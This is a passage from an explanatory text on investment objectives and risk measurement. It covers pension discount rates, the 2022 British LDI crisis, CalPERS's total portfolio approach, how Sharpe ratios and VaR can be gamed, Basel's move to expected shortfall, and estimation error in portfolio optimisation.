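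Interest rates had a similar effect. As the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds fell by about 5 percentage points, American public funds raised the share of their assets in risky investments by about 15 percentage points, while the comparison groups made no such increase. The public funds' discount rates stayed around 7.5 to 8 per cent throughout, while those of American private funds fell from 8.2 to 4.4 per cent. Andonov and colleagues also estimate that a fund whose board was made up entirely of politicians and their appointees would hold 10 percentage points more of its assets in risky investments than a fund with none on its board.

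This is fairly persuasive because American private funds faced the same markets, and Canadian and European public funds also had public sponsors, yet neither comparison group behaved the same way. But something else peculiar to American public funds, such as local politics, could explain part of the difference. These funds also underperformed their benchmarks by about half a percentage point a year, and Andonov and colleagues acknowledge that the reason might be lower skill rather than the rule.

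Two cases in the paper show why officials care about the assumed rate of return. In 1989, New York State's fund raised its rate from 8 to 8.75 per cent, which cut contributions by $325 million a year and helped close a budget deficit. In 2012, CalPERS's actuary recommended lowering the rate from 7.75 to 7.25 per cent. Staff estimated that this could raise the state's pension costs by up to 4.2 per cent of payroll, and the board lowered the rate by half the recommended amount.

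Defenders of the American approach reply that valuing a promise and deciding how much to contribute towards it are different tasks. A state government does not expect to close, so it can wait for markets to recover. If it contributes as though its assets will earn only bond returns, current workers and taxpayers will probably pay too much. CalPERS staff argued similarly in 2025 that when returns exceed the discount rate, employers and members may have contributed more than they needed to. They added that the fund adjusts contributions every year for the gap between actual results and assumptions.

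This is a reasonable case for using expected returns to plan contributions, although some economists quoted by Andonov and colleagues would use a default-free rate even for that purpose. It doesn't remove the incentive, though. When CalPERS compared reference portfolios, staff assigned a discount rate of 6.7 per cent to the mix with 70 per cent in shares and 6.8 per cent to the mix with 75 per cent, and warned that the safer mix would raise contributions. For the example fund, a difference of 0.1 points would change the reported shortfall by about 20 million. Staff showed some restraint by keeping the rate at 6.8 per cent for an 80 per cent mix with a median forecast return of 7.0 per cent. But they conceded that a rate that proves too high is very difficult to lower, because lowering it raises contributions at once.

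Each side can cite CalPERS's long-run record. In its preliminary 2025–26 results, CalPERS reported a return of 6.81 per cent a year over the 20 years to June 2026, just above its present discount rate. But for at least the first several of those years, it assumed a return of 7.75 per cent.

Risky holdings remain common. Campbell (2026), in *Alternative Assets in Public Pensions*, calculated that the median American public plan had 29.5 per cent of its money in assets such as private equity, property and hedge funds in fiscal 2024. She found only weak correlations between these holdings and plans' funded ratios, so poor funding alone does not explain which plans hold them.

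### The British pension crisis of September 2022

Most British private pension funds could not choose a discount rate in this way, and many focused on making the value of their assets move with the value of the pensions they owed. For the example fund, raising the duration of its assets from 6 to 18 could mean swapping 600 million of shares for bonds with a duration of 20. But the fund needs the higher return on shares to close its shortfall. Liability-driven investment (LDI) lets it keep more of its shares by borrowing to buy the bonds. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament that British funds had over £1 trillion in LDI strategies.

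Suppose the example fund sells 300 million of shares and puts the money into an LDI fund, which borrows another 300 million and buys 600 million of gilts (British government bonds). Interest rates then rise by 1.3 percentage points while, for simplicity, share prices stay the same.

| Millions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 1,100 | 843 |
| Pension fund's assets, net of the LDI debt | 1,000 | 766 |
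| Pension fund's shortfall | 100 | 77 |
| Gilts in the LDI fund | 600 | 444 |
| LDI fund's debt | 300 | 300 |
| LDI fund's own capital | 300 | 144 |

The hedge has worked, and the pension fund is closer to having enough money to pay everyone. But the LDI fund's gilts are now worth 3.1 times its capital, up from 2 times. To return to 2 times, the pension fund must pay in 78 million at short notice, or the LDI fund must sell 156 million of gilts. The pension fund has more than 600 million of other assets, but its trustees may need days to approve a transfer and weeks to sell property.

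In September 2022 this happened to many funds at once. The British government announced large tax cuts on 23 September. By 28 September, the yield on 30-year gilts had risen by 1.3 percentage points in three trading days, according to *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023). That was three times larger than any previous move over a similar period, and risk managers had typically tested for a rise of at most one point. On 26 September, LDI managers' warnings to the Bank implied that funds would sell at least an extra £50 billion of long-dated gilts in a short time, in a market that had recently traded about £12 billion a day. Such sales would push prices down further and force other funds to sell. Cunliffe wrote that by the next evening several managers expected some of their funds to owe more than they owned.

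The Bank announced on 28 September that it would buy gilts, and 30-year yields fell by more than a percentage point that day. It initially allowed for purchases of up to £65 billion. Alexander and colleagues report that it bought £19.3 billion by 14 October and had sold all of it by 12 January 2023.

The PPF (2022) estimated that the combined funding ratio of British schemes improved from 125.1 to 134.8 per cent over the same month, September. It cautioned that it lacked the data to accurately track changes in leveraged LDI holdings, so the true rise may have been smaller. A board looking only at the ratio would still have had little warning. The funds had hedged the value of their pensions, but that value didn't reflect whether they could produce cash within days. Spare cash earned little and added nothing to the hedge, so the funds had a reason to hold little of it, much as the theorem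 on omitted attributes predicts.

Members can lose from this even if the ratio recovers. If the example LDI fund had sold 156 million of gilts and yields had then fallen by one percentage point, the pension fund would have missed about 31 million of gains just as its pensions became more expensive again.

In *What caused the LDI crisis?*, Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) compared gilts of similar maturity that LDI funds held in different amounts. They estimated that forced selling lowered prices by about 7 per cent at the peak, roughly half of the total fall. Pension schemes had ample assets to back the debt, which never exceeded 15 to 20 per cent of the combined balance sheet of schemes and LDI funds. But the assets were not where they were needed, and the problem was worst in pooled LDI funds, where many small schemes had to provide money together.

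Regulators responded with a constraint. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that LDI funds should be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least about 2.5 percentage points, as Breeden explained in *The building blocks of resilience*. Pinter and colleagues think the separation between schemes and their LDI funds was a more important cause than excessive borrowing, and would make it easier to move money between them. In their example, a scheme that borrowed directly would have withstood a fall in gilt prices that wiped out an LDI fund's capital. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that British rules seem to let schemes borrow only for temporary cash needs, which limits that solution. A larger cushion is less elegant, but it protects cash without requiring schemes to reorganise first.

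### The total portfolio approach

Under a traditional strategic asset allocation, the board sets a percentage for each asset class and judges each against its own benchmark. A property team can then succeed by beating a property index, even in a year when the fund would have done better to own no property. Under the total portfolio approach, the fund judges a purchase by whether it improves the whole portfolio compared with whatever the fund would sell to pay for it. Invesco's *Understanding the Total Portfolio Approach* describes the main difference as governance, because staff gain flexibility and need stronger oversight. Earlier adopters include the Canada Pension Plan and New Zealand's sovereign fund.

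According to Preqin's *US pension fund CalPERS adopts total portfolio approach* (2026), CalPERS's board voted unanimously for the total portfolio approach in November 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The 75/25 reference portfolio carries slightly more market risk than the old allocation, which CalPERS staff treated as equivalent to a 72/28 mix. The new active risk limit of 4 points is below the roughly 4.5 points the old ranges allowed in total, but well above the 2.3 points staff were using at the time. Staff expected to operate between 2.5 and 3.5 points.

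CalPERS's announcement, reposted by Mondo Visione, cites a survey in which large funds using the approach earned 1.3 per cent more a year over ten years than funds using strategic asset allocation. The funds that chose this approach early tended to be large and well staffed, so the survey can't show how much of the difference came from the approach. *Rearranging the Deck Chairs on CalPERS $500 Billion Ship* (2026), an opinion article in RealClearMarkets, is pessimistic about the approach's prospects at CalPERS, calling it "the right framework in the wrong institution".

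The change removes conflicts between asset-class targets, but CalPERS still judges staff on assets alone, against a reference portfolio of shares and bonds. It considers pensions when it chooses the portfolio's mix, which it reviews every four years with a check halfway through, and when it sets contributions each year. Between reviews, staff can beat the reference portfolio while falling interest rates make the pensions more expensive to secure. The reported funding ratio won't show this increase either, because CalPERS discounts pensions at 6.8 per cent, whatever bonds yield, until the board changes the rate. Invesco notes that some investors using the approach instead judge long-term results against the objectives in their mandate, which would let a pension fund include its liabilities in the measure.

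### What members want besides money

All of these objectives assume that members care only about money. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales challenged a similar assumption about shareholders in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). Suppose a company can earn 10 million by polluting a river, and its owners would give up 15 million to keep the river clean. If cleaning it afterwards costs 5 million, the company can pollute, and the owners can pay for the cleaning and keep 5 million. If cleaning costs 30 million, the profit would not cover it, and the owners would rather the company did not pollute. Hart and Zingales therefore argue that companies should let shareholders vote on broad policy when harm is hard to separate from profit.

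A pension fund would first have to find out what its members want. *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* (2021), by Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets, studies a Dutch fund that gave members a vote on its sustainable-investment policy. About two-thirds of participants favoured pressing companies harder on social and environmental goals, even when they expected this to reduce returns. The vote had consequences, which makes it better evidence than an opinion poll. But members who respond may care more about the subject than those who don't, and a member on the losing side usually can't move their pension elsewhere.

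The fiduciary objection is that trustees hold the money to pay pensions and may not spend it on other causes, however popular. CalPERS says its board has resisted pressure to sell investments on grounds other than performance. Its investment policy includes sustainability as a way to improve returns and resilience. This fits the fiduciary duty and gives no weight to what members want for its own sake. A board with several aims can also excuse failure at one by pointing to another.

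The objection is strongest where someone other than the members pays. If public employers must cover a shortfall, members who vote for lower returns are partly voting to spend taxpayers' money. Where members bear the investment losses themselves, the money is mostly theirs, and ignoring a clear majority is harder to justify. The board would still have to turn the preference into an investment rule. It can exclude an industry, which is easy to check but doesn't limit how much return is given up, or it can put a price on something like carbon emissions and defend that price to members who disagree.

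### Risk questionnaires for individual savers

People who save for retirement in their own accounts have no board to set the objective. An adviser or automated service often asks them to fill in a questionnaire, with questions such as what they would do if their savings fell by a fifth, and converts the answers into a score and the score into a portfolio. In effect, the questionnaire supplies λ, the weight on risk in the formula for return minus a penalty for variance. If shares are the only risky asset, that formula gives the best share of savings to hold in them as:

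share = extra return expected from shares / (λ × variance of shares)

If shares have an extra return of 4 per cent and a standard deviation of 16 per cent, a λ of 2 means holding 78 per cent in shares, a λ of 3 means 52 per cent and a λ of 5 means 31 per cent. A short tick-box questionnaire can't measure λ precisely enough to tell 2 from 3, and people may answer differently after a market fall or when the same question is worded in terms of gains instead of losses.

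Even a perfect measure of attitude to risk would leave out the saver's circumstances. Suppose a 30-year-old with 20,000 saved and a 62-year-old with 200,000 saved get the same score, and each holds 60 per cent in shares. If share prices fall by 40 per cent and the rest of the portfolio is unchanged, each loses 24 per cent. The younger saver loses 4,800 and has decades of contributions ahead, while the older one loses 48,000 and may need the money in three years.

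The score may also have little influence on the portfolio. In *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), Stephen Foerster and colleagues found that among Canadian clients, the adviser's identity explained considerably more of the variation in portfolio risk than the clients' risk tolerance, age and other characteristics did. The advisers' own portfolios strongly predicted what they chose for their clients. An adviser who wanted to fit the portfolio to the saver would also need to know when the saver will need the money, how much income it has to provide and what other income the saver has.

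## Choosing a measure of return and risk

A board that has settled its objective still has to score the portfolios its managers propose. Investors mostly do this with variance, the Sharpe ratio, value-at-risk (VaR) or expected shortfall (ES). Each measure reduces a range of possible outcomes to one number, so portfolios with very different risks can get the same score. An optimiser works only with that score, so it cannot distinguish these portfolios as a person might.

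### Variance

Variance is the average squared distance of a return R from its mean:

Var(R) = E[(R − E[R])²]

The square root of variance is the standard deviation, which investors usually call volatility. An analyst can calculate a portfolio's variance from the variances and correlations of its holdings, and a computer can quickly find the best trade-off between mean and variance among thousands of assets. If returns follow a normal distribution, the mean and variance describe them completely.

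Many investments have returns that are far from normally distributed. One that gains 1 in 99 years out of 100 and loses 99 in the remaining year has an average return of zero and a variance of 99. A lottery ticket that loses 1 in 99 years and gains 99 in the remaining year has the same average and variance, but only the first investment could ruin a pension fund. People generally pay extra to avoid disasters and to own lottery tickets, so investments like the first tend to offer higher average returns, and an optimiser that penalises only variance will select them.

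A portfolio's measured variance can also be lower than its true variance. Funds that own property or private companies rely on appraisals, which tend to lag behind the market. Suppose the return a fund reports each quarter is the average of its true returns for that quarter and the previous one. If the true returns are independent, the reported variance is half the true variance, and an optimiser using the reported figures will put too much money in the fund.

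### The Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the risk-free rate r by the standard deviation σ of that excess return:

S = (E[R] − r) / σ

William Sharpe proposed the Sharpe ratio, which divides excess return by its volatility, in 1966 for judging mutual funds. A manager who borrows to double every position doubles both the excess return and its volatility, so borrowing alone leaves the ratio unchanged. This lets an investor choose the best manager first and then decide how much risk to take.

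The Sharpe ratio counts unusually good returns as risk. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) describes a hypothetical analyst who always knows which companies in an industry will do better over the coming year, buys the better half and bets against the worse half. Because of this foresight, the strategy made money every year on American data for 1981 to 1999, typically about 64 per cent in a single industry. Yet a fund that divided its money equally among such analysts, one for each industry, would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26.

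A very good year can lower a manager's Sharpe ratio because it raises the standard deviation as well as the average. A manager with excess returns of 10, 10, 10 and 40 per cent has an average of 17.5, a standard deviation of 13 and a Sharpe ratio of 1.3. If the manager gave away half of the best year's return, the average would fall to 12.5 and the standard deviation to 4.3, so the ratio would more than double to 2.9.

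### Raising the ratio without skill

Managers can sell their best returns to other investors instead of giving them away. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share or an index later at a fixed price, called the strike. A manager who sells calls receives a premium now and gives up gains above the strike. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at the strike, so a manager who sells puts receives a premium and has to pay out if the price falls below the strike.

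Goetzmann and colleagues calculated how much this can achieve for an index with an expected return of 15 per cent, a volatility of 15 per cent and an interest rate of 5 per cent. They priced the options with the standard Black–Scholes formulas, so the manager gains nothing from mispriced options.

| Portfolio, with the index at 100 | Sharpe ratio over one year |
|---|---|
| The index alone | 0.631 |
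| The index, with 0.84 calls sold at a strike of 101 | 0.731 |
| The index, with 2.58 puts sold at 88 and 0.77 calls sold at 112 | 0.743 |
| The best possible combination of options | 0.748 |

A severe crash would wipe out the portfolio in the third row. If the index fell from 100 to 60, the manager would owe 2.58 × 28, or 72, on the puts and have only 60 in shares, plus about 5 from the premiums. In the model behind these figures, a fall that large within a year has a probability of less than 1 in 100,000. But CalPERS's staff estimated that its 75/25 mix would have fallen even further in the 2007–09 crisis, although that crisis lasted more than a year.

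A manager can also raise the Sharpe ratio by changing how much to borrow partway through the period. Suppose 40 per cent of the period has passed, past returns had a volatility of 15 per cent, and the best Sharpe ratio available from now on is 0.6. By Goetzmann and colleagues' formula, a manager whose excess return has averaged 10 per cent should aim for about 9 per cent over the rest of the period to maximise the overall ratio. A manager who has averaged only 2 per cent should aim for about 30 per cent, with a volatility of 50 per cent. If the average so far is negative, the manager should borrow as much as possible. A board that ranks managers by their Sharpe ratio therefore gives those with poor results a reason to take much more risk.

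Option selling looks especially good in a short record. The finance professor Andrew Lo illustrated this in 2001 with an imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that sold puts on the S&P 500 index of American shares. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, the fund would have turned $100 million into $2.7 billion between 1992 and 1999 without a losing year. That is a continuously compounded return of 41 per cent a year, against 16 per cent for the index. The strategy required no skill, and the record didn't show how much the fund could lose in a crash.

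Something similar seems to have happened at a real fund. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a newspaper account of Integral Investment Management, a Texan hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. Part of its strategy appears to have been selling puts on American share indexes, and its manager reportedly told clients they could lose money only if the shares involved fell by more than 30 per cent. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million.

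### A measure that is harder to manipulate

The same four economists later looked for a measure that a manager without skill could not raise. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007) shows that one exists under certain conditions, and that it resembles the average of a power utility function over the fund's past returns. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, gives the formula, which can be written as:

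Θ = [1 / ((1 − γ) × Δt)] × ln( average of [(1 + R) / (1 + r)]^(1 − γ) )

R is the fund's return in each period, r is the risk-free rate, Δt is the length of a period in years, and γ (gamma) sets how strongly the measure penalises risk. The measure gives the steady excess return that an investor with this γ would find as good as the fund's actual returns. The 2007 article uses a γ of 2 or 3 in its examples, and the fund-rating company Morningstar uses 3 in a very similar measure.

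Suppose a fund beats the risk-free rate by 10 per cent in each of nine years and falls 60 per cent short of it in the tenth. Its average excess return is 3 per cent a year, which is higher than a rival's steady 2 per cent. With γ at 3, the rival scores 2.0 per cent and the first fund scores minus 15.7 per cent, because a 60 per cent loss leaves so little money. The measure also removes the incentive to gamble after a poor start, since past results don't change which future strategy has the highest expected score.

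The guarantee holds only if the benchmark is already the best portfolio for an investor with the chosen γ and no special information, a condition that can easily fail. In the earlier risk questionnaire example, an investor with a risk weight of 3 held only 52 per cent in shares. If the benchmark is entirely in those shares and the board sets γ to 3, a manager with no skill can raise the score from about 0.2 to 1.0 per cent a year by moving half the money into cash. The board can prevent this by choosing a γ that fits the benchmark, but then the measure reflects the market's attitude to risk, which may differ from the members'.

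The penalty for rare, large losses is also smaller than one might expect from the name "manipulation-proof". Maillard calculated it for a γ of 3 and a monthly volatility of 6 per cent, or about 21 per cent a year. The ordinary penalty for volatility is then about 6.5 percentage points a year. Each extra unit of negative skewness, a standard measure of how far returns lean towards large losses, raises that penalty by only about 3 per cent, or 0.2 points a year. A manager who earns more than this for taking on crash risk will improve the score. The extra return may be a fair reward for an investor with a γ of 3, but it could be too little for a fund that can't survive the crash.

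The measure also can't reflect a loss that hasn't happened. After its first nine years, the fund in the example above would have scored 9.5 per cent.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

VaR and ES measure losses directly. If L is the loss over a given period, with a gain counted as a negative loss, VaR at a confidence level p is:

VaRₚ(L) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ p

A 99 per cent VaR of 10 million over one day means that the chance of losing more than 10 million in a day is at most 1 per cent. ES averages the VaRs at every level above p:

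ESₚ(L) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR_q(L) dq, for q from p to 1

The 99 per cent ES is therefore the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases.

VaR became popular partly because it expresses the risk of shares, bonds and currencies as a single amount of money that a board can understand. Wang (2021), in *Goodhart's Law and Risk Optimization*, adds that VaR is easy to forecast and to check against results, and that small errors in the data have little effect on it. Wang credits ES with capturing the size of extreme losses, rewarding diversification properly and being convex. Convexity matters to an optimiser because, in a convex problem, any solution that is the best among its neighbours is also the best overall.

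A single trade shows how VaR can mislead. A manager receives 1 for certain and has to pay out 100 with a probability of 0.8 per cent. The expected profit is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. With a probability of 99.2 per cent the manager simply keeps the 1, so the 99 per cent VaR is −1, which is a gain. In the worst 1 per cent of cases, the manager loses 99 four times out of five and gains 1 the rest of the time:

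ES = (0.8 × 99 − 0.2 × 1) / 1 = 79

Suppose the manager now doubles the trade, or instead adds a second trade on the same terms whose outcome is independent of the first.

| Position | Expected profit | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trade | 0.2 | −1 | 79 |
| The same trade at double the size | 0.4 | −2 | 158 |
| Two independent trades | 0.4 | 98 | 98.6 |

Doubling the bet makes the manager safer as measured by VaR. Spreading the money over two bets makes the manager much less safe by the same measure, because the chance that at least one of the two trades goes wrong is 1.6 per cent, which is above the 1 per cent threshold. An optimiser that maximises expected profit under a VaR limit would therefore make the single trade as large as it could. Even variance would be a better guide here, because doubling one trade quadruples the variance, while adding an independent trade of the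 same size only doubles it.

An optimiser can exploit ES too, though less easily. A portfolio that loses 79 with a probability of 1 per cent and one that loses 7,900 with a probability of 0.01 per cent both have a 99 per cent ES of 79, if they otherwise break even. A fund with assets of 1,000 could survive only the first loss. Calculating ES also requires knowing how likely the rare losses are, and estimates from small samples are unstable. If the manager in the example made the trade once a day for 250 days, there would be a 13 per cent chance of seeing no losses, and the ES calculated from such a record would be a gain of 1.

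### How a VaR limit can make a crash worse

A VaR limit can increase extreme losses even if the manager isn't trying to game it. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) analyses investors who maximise their utility within a VaR limit. In a simplified example with three possible markets, an investor starts with 100, and their utility is the logarithm of their final wealth. The price column gives today's price of a contract that pays 1 in that market and nothing otherwise.

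| Market | Probability | Price of 1 | Final wealth, no limit | Final wealth, VaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 0.69 | 116 | 107 |
| Slump | 19% | 0.28 | 68 | 90 |
| Crash | 1% | 0.03 | 33 | 31 |

The limit allows at most a 1 per cent probability of losing more than 10. To meet it, the investor has to end a slump with at least 90, and pays for this by taking less in the other two markets. The limit sets no minimum for wealth in a crash, and protection against a crash costs three times its average payout, compared with about one and a half times for protection against a slump. The investor therefore reduces the loss in a slump by accepting a larger loss in a crash, which is rarer.

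Basak and Shapiro found that investors with a VaR limit often choose to hold more in risky assets than investors without one, and so lose more when losses occur. If many investors have such limits, share prices become more volatile in falling markets. Basak and Shapiro suggested limiting the expected size of losses instead.

The result depends on how the model describes markets. When Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps, the institution moved towards insuring its whole portfolio, which eased the problem. Both models describe what a rational investor would do, so they are better evidence of the incentive than of how much real funds have lost by following it.

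### Perceived and actual risk

So far the optimiser has known the true probabilities. In practice it works from a model that is at least slightly wrong, and the choice of measure affects how much those errors matter. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2019), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, call the institution's best model X and the unknown truth Z. The institution picks the position g that minimises a risk measure ρ under X. It then has:

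- a perceived risk, ρ(g(X)), which is the risk of that position if the model is right;
- an actual risk, ρ(g(Z)), which is the risk of the same position in reality;
- a solvency gap, which is the actual risk minus the perceived risk.

A bank that holds capital equal to its perceived risk falls short by the size of the solvency gap. Embrechts and colleagues distinguish this shortfall from regret at not having found the best position for Z, which nobody could have found without knowing Z. They call a measure robust in a given problem if the solvency gap shrinks to zero as the model gets closer to the truth.

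In Wang's simulations, for example, an insurer assumes that its loss follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, but the true average is 1.01. Other firms will take on any part of the loss, at a price that rises with the size of the total loss. Passing on all of it would cost 2, but the insurer can spend only 1. It chooses which part to pass on by minimising either the 99 per cent VaR or the 97.5 per cent ES of the loss it keeps.

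| | Minimising VaR | Minimising ES |
|---|---|---|
| What the insurer keeps | The first 0.77 of any loss, but the whole of any loss above 4.61 | In effect, the first 1.15 of any loss |
| Perceived risk | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Actual risk | 4.65 | 1.15 |
| Solvency gap | 3.88 | Practically zero |

The insurer that minimises VaR leaves the largest 1 per cent of losses unprotected, because they don't affect its VaR, and spends the money on reducing the others. This works only if those largest losses have a probability of no more than 1 per cent. When the average loss is 1.01, their probability is 1.05 per cent and VaR rises to 4.65, the same as if the insurer had bought no protection.

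Embrechts and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally. They study three problems. An institution can take any position it can afford in the first, reduce an existing loss but not bet against it in the second, and choose any position whose loss stays between zero and a fixed maximum in the third. In the first, an optimiser can reduce VaR without limit, much as the manager could by enlarging the 0.8 per cent trade, so no best position exists. In the other two, under mild conditions, the best position has a sudden jump in losses exactly at the chosen percentile, and VaR is not robust. ES is robust in all three, again under mild conditions. With ES, the best position in the first problem is a complete hedge, which leaves nothing for a model error to affect.

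The ES result holds only if the average loss is finite under every model the institution considers. Embrechts and colleagues note that this condition can fail for risks such as climate change or banks' operational failures. The best positions under the two measures can also look alike, with a large loss in a few expensive scenarios and a small one elsewhere, but only ES includes the large loss in the reported risk.

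In 2010 Rama Cont and two co-authors had reached the opposite ranking, with VaR more robust than ES, because they asked how much an error in the data would change the measured risk of a fixed portfolio. Suppose a record covers 1,000 days, the ten largest losses average 3 and the largest is 5. If someone mistypes the largest as 50, the 99 per cent ES rises from 3 to 7.5, while VaR doesn't change.

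Both findings can be true because VaR is stable except where losses jump at the chosen percentile. A portfolio chosen for reasons other than its VaR is unlikely to have a jump at exactly that point. If the insurer had kept its whole loss, for instance, the change in the average from 1 to 1.01 would have moved VaR only from 4.61 to 4.65. But an optimiser that minimises VaR creates a jump there, because it can add losses beyond the percentile without raising VaR. VaR can therefore be sensible for reporting a portfolio's risk even though it is dangerous to use when choosing the portfolio.

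One possible remedy is to minimise the worst value at risk (VaR) across all models within a small distance of the original model, X. Embrechts and colleagues solved one case and found that VaR became robust, but the solution still carried a large loss with a small probability. The jump to that loss had only moved a little further away.

Wang argues that real institutions have held positions of this kind, citing the Swiss bank UBS before the financial crisis. UBS's risk systems treated the top-rated slices of collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by pools of debt) as almost riskless, although they paid more than safe assets. UBS increased its holdings of these slices more than tenfold between February 2006 and September 2007. This fits the theory, but the bank also relied on credit ratings that turned out to be wrong, so its choice of risk measure can't explain the whole episode.

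### Basel's move to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, decided in 2016 to replace 99 per cent VaR with 97.5 per cent ES in the models banks use to calculate capital for their trading. Lowering the percentage keeps the requirement about the same for ordinary risks. If losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the old measure gives 23.3 and the new one 23.4. For the trade with a 0.8 per cent chance of paying out 100, the old measure shows a gain of 1 and the new one a loss of 31.

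Banks still use VaR to check their models against results, because a supervisor can simply count the days on which losses exceeded it. Canada and Japan applied the new rules in 2024 and Switzerland in 2025, but in 2025 the European Commission postponed them for another year, to January 2027. American regulators proposed a version in 2023, and the Federal Reserve announced broad changes to it in 2024. For insurance, Wang's 2021 summary lists VaR for the European Union, ES for Switzerland and both for the United States.

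### JPMorgan's change of model in 2012

A bank can also bring its reported risk within a limit by changing the model. In January 2012, credit-derivative trades by JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office pushed both the office and the whole bank over their VaR limits. Staff in the office considered the existing VaR model too conservative and had been developing a new one. The bank approved it at the end of the month, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. A US Senate subcommittee, which published its investigation in March 2013, concluded that the new model ended the breach and allowed the traders to take on more risk. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

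The new model also contained mistakes. The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of by their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility. The bank returned to the old model in May 2012 and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

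Switching to ES would not have prevented this. When losses follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, each measure is a fixed multiple of volatility, so a formula that halves the volatility halves both.

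## Estimating inputs and selecting strategies from past data

JPMorgan's spreadsheet error distorted one estimate of volatility. Even with correct formulas, a fund has to estimate the expected return, volatility and correlations of every asset it might buy, because nobody can observe these values in advance. Its analysts base most of these estimates on past data, and the optimiser uses them as if they were exact.

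### The mean-variance problem

In 1952 Harry Markowitz described portfolio selection as a trade-off between expected return and variance. An investor who divides a portfolio among N assets, with a share or weight wᵢ in asset i, solves:

minimise: Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ σᵢⱼ

subject to: Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ = the target return

Here μᵢ is the expected return of asset i, and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of assets i and j, which is their correlation multiplied by their volatilities. The double sum is the portfolio's variance. A weight is negative if the investor sells the asset short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. With 100 assets, the investor needs 100 expected returns and 5,050 variances and covariances.

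One of the solutions has the highest Sharpe ratio. For two assets with the same volatility and a correlation of ρ, its weights are in the proportion:

(μ₁ − ρμ₂) : (μ₂ − ρμ₁)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are expected returns above the risk-free rate.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an example of two assets that each have an expected return of 8 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, with a correlation of 0.99 between them. Since the assets are equally good, the best portfolio holds half of each. If an analyst instead estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent, the calculated weights change to 635 per cent and −535 per cent. This is because each weight is proportional to the asset's own expected return minus 0.99 times the other's, which gives 9 − 7.92 = 1.08 for the first asset and 8 − 8.91 = −0.91 for the second. Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives the weights.

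The table shows the weight of the first asset for other estimates and correlations. The true return is always 8 per cent.

| Estimated return of first asset | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8.1% | 51% | 56% | 112% |
| 9.0% | 59% | 106% | 635% |

When two assets are close substitutes, buying one and selling the other looks almost riskless, so a tiny difference in estimated return justifies a huge position. The analyst in the example would forecast a return of 14.4 per cent with a volatility of 26 per cent, a Sharpe ratio of 0.55. The portfolio's true expected return is still 8 per cent, so its true Sharpe ratio is 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the equal split. Such mistakes are common. With ten years of data, the estimated gap between these two assets' returns would be wrong by a percentage point or more about a quarter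 of the time.

In 1989 Richard Michaud argued that mean-variance optimisers maximise error. They put the most money into assets for which the analyst has overestimated returns and underestimated risks. This is another case of the optimiser's curse, and short selling makes it worse by letting the investor take positions worth several times the portfolio. In American industry data, DeMiguel and colleagues found that the best weights in hindsight ranged from −322 to 145 per cent. When they re-estimated the inputs every month from recent data, the weights ranged from about −3.8 million to 970,000 per cent. The last step in calculating the weights is to divide by a sum, and the weights become this large when that sum is close to zero.

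### How much risk noise adds

An analyst can avoid estimating expected returns by looking for the portfolio with the lowest variance. The covariances still contain noise, and Kondor, Pafka and Nagy (2005), in *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures*, give a simple formula for its effect. If there are N assets and T past observations of each, the chosen portfolio's true volatility divided by the lowest attainable volatility is on average:

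1 / √(1 − N/T)

The optimiser also understates risk, because it chooses weights that cancel out the fluctuations in this particular sample. Under the same assumptions, the reported volatility is about √(1 − N/T) times the lowest attainable volatility. The table gives both for 250 observations, about a year of daily returns.

| Assets | True volatility (lowest attainable = 1) | Volatility the optimiser reports |
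|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 240 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

With 200 assets, the fund takes five times as much risk as its software reports. With 250 or more, some combination of assets has zero variance in the sample, so the problem no longer has a meaningful answer.

The formula assumes normally distributed returns, a market that doesn't change, unlimited short selling, and large numbers of assets and observations. Kondor and colleagues found that it matched their simulations well even with moderate numbers of both. They expect real market conditions, apart from limits on short selling, to make the problem no easier.

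The weights can be wrong even when the total risk is tolerable. Suppose a fund chooses among 100 equally good, independent assets using 500 observations. Each asset should have a weight of 1 per cent. Noise in the estimates raises total volatility by only 12 per cent, but a typical weight is off by half a percentage point. If the fund updates its estimates daily, dropping the oldest day each time, the weights change slowly and look stable, although they stay far from the correct values. The fund would see how much the weights depend on chance only if it compared estimates from separate periods.

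Kondor and colleagues also distinguish measuring the risk of an existing portfolio from choosing a new one. An analyst measures risk by adding up estimated covariances, and many of the errors cancel. But to choose weights, the optimiser has to invert the covariance matrix, which magnifies errors in the combinations of assets that appear least risky.

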